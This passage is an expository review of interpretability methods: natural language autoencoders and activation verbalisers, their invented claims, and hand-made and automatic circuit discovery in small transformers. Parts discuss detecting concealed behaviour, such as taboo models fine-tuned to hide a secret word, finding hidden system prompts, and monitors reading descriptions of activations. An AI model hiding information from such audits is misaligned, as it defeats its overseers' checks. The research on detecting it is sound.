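The reward depends on how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from a description, whether or not the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify an activation, and that a false text can be enough. If the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about the Korean royal court, the reconstructor, which trains on these descriptions, learns which activations go with that phrase. It can then return an accurate activation for a passage that mentions no king. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a similar argument, that in practice reconstruction quality does not reliably indicate whether individual claims are true.

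The two models could in principle develop a private code, and some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To check the final NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the text. That makes a hidden code unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing or translating a false sentence preserves its meaning.

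Copying the input text into the description is another shortcut, because a reconstructor can recover much of the activation from the text. NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text, and how much they quote depends on the NLA's design. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured this in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The longest run copied from the text averaged 2.8 tokens for a standard NLA and 11.2 tokens for one that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions.

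### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 then split each description into claims and checked them against the document, though it occasionally made mistakes.

Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Other inventions are harder to explain, such as the line "Wearing my white jacket" in the description of a couplet about a carrot, which wasn't in the prompt.

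True claims were also more likely to recur. The researchers had the verbaliser describe the activation at each of a document's last ten tokens, then counted how many earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Repetition is useful evidence, but the descriptions aren't independent. Neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a verbaliser that misreads one could easily misread the next in the same way.

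The reconstructor can also be used to check the claims in a description. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on the right subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for single claims were too noisy to show whether a given claim is true.

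The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. These checks all concern claims about the text, which a reader could verify anyway. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked against the text, and nobody knows whether such claims are invented more or less often. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, advises reading for themes and confirming a finding by other methods before relying on it.

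### Changing the output by editing a description

An NLA also allows a causal test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

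The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description. They passed both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then steered the model at the line break only, by changing its activation h to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With enough strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

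Replacing the activation instead of adding a direction to it had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. The partial success on Opus may therefore come from a poor choice of layer.

The word "mouse" appears in the edited text, so Δ might promote "mouse" wherever it is added. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description at one token of the system prompt so that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the resulting direction. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did, although the edit had not mentioned any particular answer. This is better evidence that the description had captured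 something the model used. But Opus's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and it apparently did not occur when the researchers ran the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments test one theme of a description. The sentences around it could still be invented, and in the couplet's description several were.

### Verbalisers trained on known answers

Other verbalisers learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with *LatentQA*, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to more kinds of question. SAEVerbalizer, from Meng and colleagues, applies the approach to the directions of SAE features. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, also trained verbalisers to predict the results of experiments on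 the subject model.

| Method | Training data | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Questions about instructions that the subject model had received | Finding hidden system prompts, recalling facts, steering |
| Activation oracles | The LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and prediction of nearby text; about a million examples | Finding secrets and other changes in fine-tuned models |
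| SAEVerbalizer | Up to 48,000 filtered Neuronpedia labels | Agreement with labels of new features |
| Belinda Li and colleagues' explainers | Feature labels, results of activation patching, results of deleting part of the input | Predicting new labels and new results |

Each of LatentQA's training examples combines an activation, a question and an answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes the answers and the prompts that produce the activations. A prompt might tell the subject model to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser then receives activations from the conversation and has to answer a question about the assistant's tone. The correct answer is known from the instruction, but relying on instructions limits the training to properties that someone can put into a prompt.

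Activation oracles are also trained on a task that needs no labels, in which they receive activations from a stretch of up to 20 tokens and predict the text just before or after it. Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned models not seen in training, including "taboo" models, which give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On another kind of secret, the lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. The oracles also guess when they should express doubt, because they aren't trained to express it.

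A question can suggest a wrong answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalisers into oracles, rewording a question could move their scores by about ten percentage points. An NLA isn't asked a question, so its unprompted remark that a user seems to be Russian is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some support for preferring NLAs. Monitors were somewhat worse at picking out the true account when they read an oracle's answer to a general request than when they read an NLA's description of the same activation. On a task about following hints, they did no better with the oracle's answers than with the NLA's descriptions.

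SAEVerbalizer's best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52% of new features that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Without training, the same model agreed on 1–2%. Neuronpedia's labels were guesses from top-activating examples, so agreement with them doesn't make an explanation correct, and an explanation that differs can be better. For example, Neuronpedia labelled a feature that was always most active on the word "forever" as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's explanation was just "forever". SAEVerbalizer can also describe combinations of features. When Meng and colleagues inserted a feature for river names together with one for overflowing, its explanation was "river overflow".

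Only Belinda Li and colleagues trained explainers on the results of causal experiments. In one task, the explainer had to predict whether patching an activation from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris would change the answer, and to what. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, was exactly right in 64% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain Qwen, was right in 54%, and Qwen without this training in 5%. In another task, the explainer had to predict what would happen if a hint such as "Hint: A" were deleted from a multiple-choice question. The trained Qwen scored 83%, Llama 58%, and Qwen without the training 9%.

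Li and colleagues interpret these gaps as privileged access, meaning that a model can explain itself better than another model can. But at least part of the gap could arise because a copy of Qwen tends to give the same answers as Qwen, so it can predict the effect of deleting a hint by answering the question without it. For feature descriptions, an explainer's performance seems to depend on whether its activations have a similar format to those of the model it describes. Llama 3 8B described the features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B needed an extra map to convert the smaller model's activations to its own format. It scored 64 out of 100 when this map started from random values and was trained only along with the rest of the explainer, and 74 when the researchers first trained the map to align the two models' activations.

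### Reading the activation or guessing

A verbaliser's correct answers are hard to interpret because it has learned many facts about the world in its own training. Suppose the subject model is given "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the verbaliser outputs "France" when prompted for the country. It may have decoded "France" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Eiffel Tower" and supplied the country from its training. In the second case, it would have output "France" even if the subject model associated the tower with a different country.

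In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything beyond the input text. They used questions from earlier studies, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbaliser trained with the LatentQA method was right 64% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the original text and no activations was also right 64% of the time. Accuracy on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything beyond the input.

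A stricter test used subject models fine-tuned on facts about made-up people, which the verbaliser had never seen. The subject model was given only a person's name, and the verbaliser was asked about that person.

| Facts in the subject model | Country correct | Favourite food correct |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the person's name | 72% | 19% |
| Shuffled between people | 3% | 3% |
| Invented countries and foods | 0% | 0% |

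The verbaliser did well only where the name made the answer easy to guess. In a reversed test, the verbaliser had learned the invented facts but the subject model had not. A faithful verbaliser would have got nothing right, because the subject model's activations did not contain the facts. This one was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so luck might explain the lowest figure but not the highest.

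These results are for verbalisers with narrow training. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts, and their oracles' accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to 14% with the full training data. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the names gave no clue to the answers, the oracles must have extracted some of the facts from the activations. But the fine-tuned models could produce over 80% of the facts when prompted directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models had learned.

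Taboo models provide similar evidence for NLAs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve such models without retraining, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions. A verbaliser could infer some of these words from the model's hints, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared most often at the very start of the model's reply, before any hint. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the taboo model's, leaving mostly what fine-tuning had changed. The NLA recovered the word from these differences for most of the models. So verbalisers can read information that isn't in the text, at least when narrow fine-tuning has made it prominent.

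Activation oracles are less reliable on ordinary reasoning. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle given a model's activations from just before its answer predicted whether the model would answer A or B with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. On arithmetic problems, the oracle made up numbers. It also answered more readily when it received no activations, which suggests checking any surprising answer by asking the same question again with the activations removed.

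### Longer training and fewer false claims

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. Across 32 ways of asking, Qwen was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The descriptions apparently brought out information that was in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with either input, so an auditor with a stronger model would not have needed the NLA for this task.

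Over 12 training runs, every test score rose in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem. This is probably because such details contribute little to the fraction of variance explained (FVE), so details that help the reconstructor more replace them.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.8 checking each description against the text and against likely continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One, for an announcement about a Korean language programme, began with "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". When they added the reward only for a final 50 steps, accuracy improved substantially and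 the descriptions were hardly vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected by steering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, divide the task differently. Their system first recovers the source text from an activation, and a separate, unmodified model then answers questions about that text. The system recovered the gist of a text up to 17 percentage points more often than the best alternative, and details up to 9 points more often. Errors are easy to find because anyone can compare the recovered text with the original. However, a system trained to recover the input is poorly suited to finding what the subject model has added to it.

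### Descriptions rarely give causes

An accurate description may still not explain why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using unexpected behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The cause was the misleading names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

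One study turned many prompt-editing experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to judge whether the edit would change the subject model's behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features up to five times. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, for either of two subject models. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. Two of the study's four authors, Ong and Kantamneni, had also led the development of NLAs, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

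The tools affected the predictions, but missing or misleading information in some cases offset helpful information in others. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The NLA's output explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that better training may not fix this. One of their tests was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and scores on it stopped improving after the first 100 steps, whatever changes they made to the NLA. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

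## How researchers work out a circuit by hand

Researchers who analyse circuits look directly for causes, which verbalisers' descriptions rarely give. They change one thing in a prompt and trace the difference through the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a workflow that many early studies shared. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads and MLP layers. They then run a long series of patching experiments to rule out the parts that don't matter, and work out what the remaining parts do.

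In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues followed this procedure for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers still test new methods on the circuit from that paper.

### A narrow behaviour and a metric

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A person could find it by dropping any name that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Prompts for such a narrow task are more likely to isolate a single algorithm. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that were each one token long so that positions lined up across sentences.

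The main metric was the logit difference, the model's score (or logit) for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, partly because such sentences can continue with words other than names. The logit difference depends only on the scores of the two names, so a part of the model that raises both equally doesn't change it.

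*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also recommends the logit difference because it reveals parts of the model that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit has two important heads of this kind. Using prompts with swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

### Paired prompts

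Patching detects only what differs between two prompts, so researchers choose the difference to suit their question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to change an IOI sentence in which John and Mary go somewhere and John then gives her something.

| Change | Names in order | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| None | John, Mary, John | |
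| New names in the same pattern | Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
| The other person gives | John, Mary, Mary | The name and position of the indirect object |
| The two names trade places | Mary, John, Mary | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| No name repeats | John, Mary, Alice | Parts that respond to a repeated name |
| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant parts |

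They recommend small changes for exploring a model, because these show what information each part carries, and broad changes for checking a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues mostly used three unrelated names, which keeps the sentence's grammar but removes the repetition.

Some earlier studies instead corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda advise against this, because noise can put the model into states that real text never produces. For example, one head in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first. When noise was added, it largely stopped doing so and then appeared to harm the model's performance, although it helps on ordinary prompts.

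### The size of a patching effect

Take a clean prompt in which John gives the ball and a corrupted one in which Mary does. The logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", might be 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one. The researchers run the corrupted prompt again, but give one head the activation it had in the clean run, and the logit difference rises to 1.4. The normalised patching effect is

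(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.4 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 4.9 / 7.0 = 0.70.

Patching in this head's clean activation restores 70% of the difference. The effects of several heads can add up to more than 100%, because a late head in the clean run has already received the contributions of earlier heads, so patching it can restore their effects too.

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse, patching corrupted activations into a clean run, tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If the model needs both of two heads, restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one doesn't break it.

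A simple way to start is to patch each of the 144 attention heads in turn. When Zhang and Nanda did this for IOI, they detected only one of the three heads that mainly put the right name into the output. They concluded that finding a full circuit also requires extensive manual inspection and a more precise form of patching.

### Working back from the output

Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after the patched head, so it can't distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. They run the original sentence, give one head its activation from the changed sentence, and hold every other head at its original activation. They record the input that a chosen later part of the model receives, then run the original sentence again with only that input replaced by the recorded one. Any change in the logit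 difference must have come through the direct path from the head to that later part.

They first patched the direct path from each head to the output. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly lowered the logit difference. At the last word, these heads gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to "Mary", so the researchers hypothesised that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they multiplied the residual stream at a name by the matrix that determines what the head copies, then by the model's output matrix. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads "name-mover heads".

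Two other heads also attend to the names but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name-mover heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong.

The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head attends most to the earlier positions whose keys best match the query computed at its current position, and it copies information, called values, from those positions. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. At the last word, these heads attend mainly to the second "John". When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads because the heads reduce attention to the subject, S.

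These heads could be passing on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both were different. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
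| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Both signals affect the preference, but position has the larger effect. The sum 2.31p + 0.99t fits all six results fairly well, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted name.

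Further path patching traced the position signal to heads at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which previous-token heads have marked as coming after that name. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated sequences, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" when "Dursley" occurred earlier, but in this circuit their output carries position information. Changing the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8%.

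The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Mark it as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | The second "John" | Signal the repetition and the first position |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Signal the same by way of the marked word |
| S-inhibition | 4 | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
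| Name-mover | 3 | The last word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | The last word | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | The last word | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads unexpectedly. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did more of the same work. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. The model could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of them were removed at once, so these layers contribute something that the circuit doesn't explain.

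### Predictions for new prompts

A hypothesis about a circuit should predict behaviour on prompts that weren't used to find it. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a second mention of Mary, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. In a control where the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

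The prediction was correct, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The explanation is also incomplete, because the original analysis doesn't cover the S-inhibition heads' attention to the second "Mary".

### Checking the whole circuit

The last step tests all the parts together. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and measured the average logit difference. They replaced each ablated head's activation with its average over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names, which removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

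A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model. This means that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) is the full model's score on the task and F(C) is the circuit's. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

Circuit faithfulness can miss half of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits and needs only one of them. Either one alone would be perfectly faithful. The omission becomes visible when researchers ablate the sub-circuit they know about, because their circuit stops working and the full model doesn't. A circuit is complete if this never happens. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

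|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets by adding one part at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference. So the circuit fails the strictest version of this test.

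A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Because heads can replace each other, ablating a single head may have little effect even if that head matters. The test therefore allows researchers to remove a set K first. For every part v there should be some K for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. In the IOI circuit, every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a lenient standard, since 1% is only about 0.04.

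A simpler circuit shows why the extra criteria are useful. Without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few weaker ones, the circuit has 13 heads and a gap of 0.1 to the full model. It would be the better explanation by circuit faithfulness alone, but testing random sets and whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The same tests did not show that the larger circuit was incomplete.

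Later studies usually express circuit faithfulness as a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

(circuit − ablated) / (full model − ablated),

where "ablated" is the metric with every part of the model ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated one −3.5 and the circuit 2.8, circuit faithfulness is 6.3/7.0 = 0.90. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a share of the full model's score, so it matches this definition only if the fully ablated model scores zero.

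### Modular addition

The IOI analysis depended mainly on interventions, but in a very small model researchers can read much more of the algorithm from the weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, and much later, after about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

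The model's algorithm treats numbers as angles on a circle. It uses several frequencies, each with a whole number k and w = 2πk/113, so that adding 113 to a number leads back to the same point. To add a and b, it goes through these steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by the matching formula.
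3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The score of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The correct answer to 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7. Since 120 − 7 = 113, every cosine for c = 7 is exactly 1. With only the frequency k = 14, the wrong answer 15 would score 0.998, almost as high as 7. With all five frequencies, weighted equally for simplicity, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only about 1.4.

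Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the embedding weights. Only six frequencies had any notable size, and later parts of the model used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the weights connecting the MLP neurons to the output scores. The predicted function of a + b explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations along each direction. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

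They confirmed this account by replacing or removing parts of the model. The table gives the loss, a measure of prediction error.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

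Assigning equal probability to every answer would give a loss of 4.73, so the model did worse than guessing once the ten directions were removed. Keeping only those directions made it perform better than the original model. This is stronger evidence than researchers have for most circuits in language models.

Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also track its development during training. They measured how well the model did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did without them. The circuit developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the model lost its memorised answers.

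Reading weights in this way requires the right mathematics. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood the Fourier strategy only in retrospect, because people would simply add and carry. In earlier studies, multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to need all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that those studies had used the Fourier transform that suits addition, and that a few frequencies stood out again with the one that suits multiplication. The model converts each number to an exponent and adds the exponents, much as 8 × 4 = 2³ × 2² = 2⁵. Even for addition, the result doesn't carry over to every network, because changing the training settings can lead to different circuits, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

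### Finding the parts automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the longest step of the workflow, the patching experiments. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It works back from the output towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the activation with one from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently.

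In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On IOI, it missed the negative name-mover heads when it used the logit difference, and its results depended heavily on the threshold and the metric.

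ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which takes too long in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, therefore estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), assumes that the metric L changes along a straight line as an edge's activation e changes:

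effect ≈ (e corrupted − e clean) × slope of L at e clean.

Suppose an edge has a single activation that goes from 2 to 5 on the corrupted prompt, and that L falls by 0.2 per unit at the starting point. The estimated effect is 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6. If L then falls more slowly as the activation rises, the true effect might be only −0.3. Errors like this are common. On a task about Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in true effects and were typically about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, EAP matched circuits found by hand better overall than ACDC did. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

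EAP also misses an edge if the curve is flat at the clean activation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points, usually five, between the corrupted and clean inputs. They aimed for circuits with at least 85% of the model's performance and 1–2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. They also found that a circuit can overlap closely with a hand-made one without being faithful, so overlap is a poor way to judge these methods.

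All these methods return a list of edges. Researchers still have to choose the behaviour, the prompts, the metric and the level of detail, and work out what each part does. ACDC can find an edge between an S-inhibition head and a name mover head, but it doesn't show that the S-inhibition head turns the name mover head's attention away from a repeated name.

### Standard practice in 2026

Researchers now rarely search for a circuit's parts entirely by hand. Mueller and colleagues compared automatic methods on a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. For IOI in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, randomly chosen edges scored 0.72, EAP 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Exact patching of each edge scored 0.49, possibly because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and it was too slow to run on the larger models. EAP-IG had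 the best average score across models and tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later contest on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out parts with unstable effects.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from non-living things, shows the usual order of work. It uses EAP-IG to find candidate circuits, then tests whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. It also compares them with random edges, checks whether different prompt samples lead to the same circuits, and tries the circuits on related tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, because a single run doesn't identify a unique circuit. Some groups now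 build circuits from features instead of heads, which adds so many nodes that intervening directly on all of them becomes impractical (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026).

### Labour and coverage

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls manual circuit analysis highly time-consuming, and Haklay, Prakash and colleagues write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) that it has typically taken several researchers and substantial time. Wang and colleagues' paper had five authors, and they still left out some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. Nanda and colleagues needed "significant amounts of manual effort" for a model with one layer. Judging by the scale of these studies, a new circuit probably took months of combined work, though this is an estimate and not a recorded figure.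 Automatic localisation has since shortened the search for a circuit, but not the work of interpreting it.

Haklay and colleagues collected six circuits in which researchers had described what each group of parts does, to test whether an AI agent could reproduce the descriptions.

| Model | Task | Groups | Parts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
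| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking | 4 | 64 heads |

The first row has 18 heads instead of 26 because it leaves out the eight backup heads. Together, the six studies explain what 143 parts do, but each study covers only one narrow task. OpenAI's first automatic pipeline labelled 307,200 neurons, but none of its labels described how a neuron works with other parts. The largest model in the table has 7 billion parameters, and its circuit covers only short prompts about which object is in which box.

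## How far a hand-made circuit analysis can be trusted

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness score, much as they judge a label by its simulation or detection score. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small scored 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated this measurement with small changes to the method and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

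### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers who measure a circuit's faithfulness can ablate whole heads or only the connections between heads. They can replace the activations with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, either at every token or only at tokens where the circuit doesn't use that part. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found no two that made all these choices the same way.

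Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model did. Ablating at every token lowered the score, and computing the averages used in the ablation from more prompts raised it.

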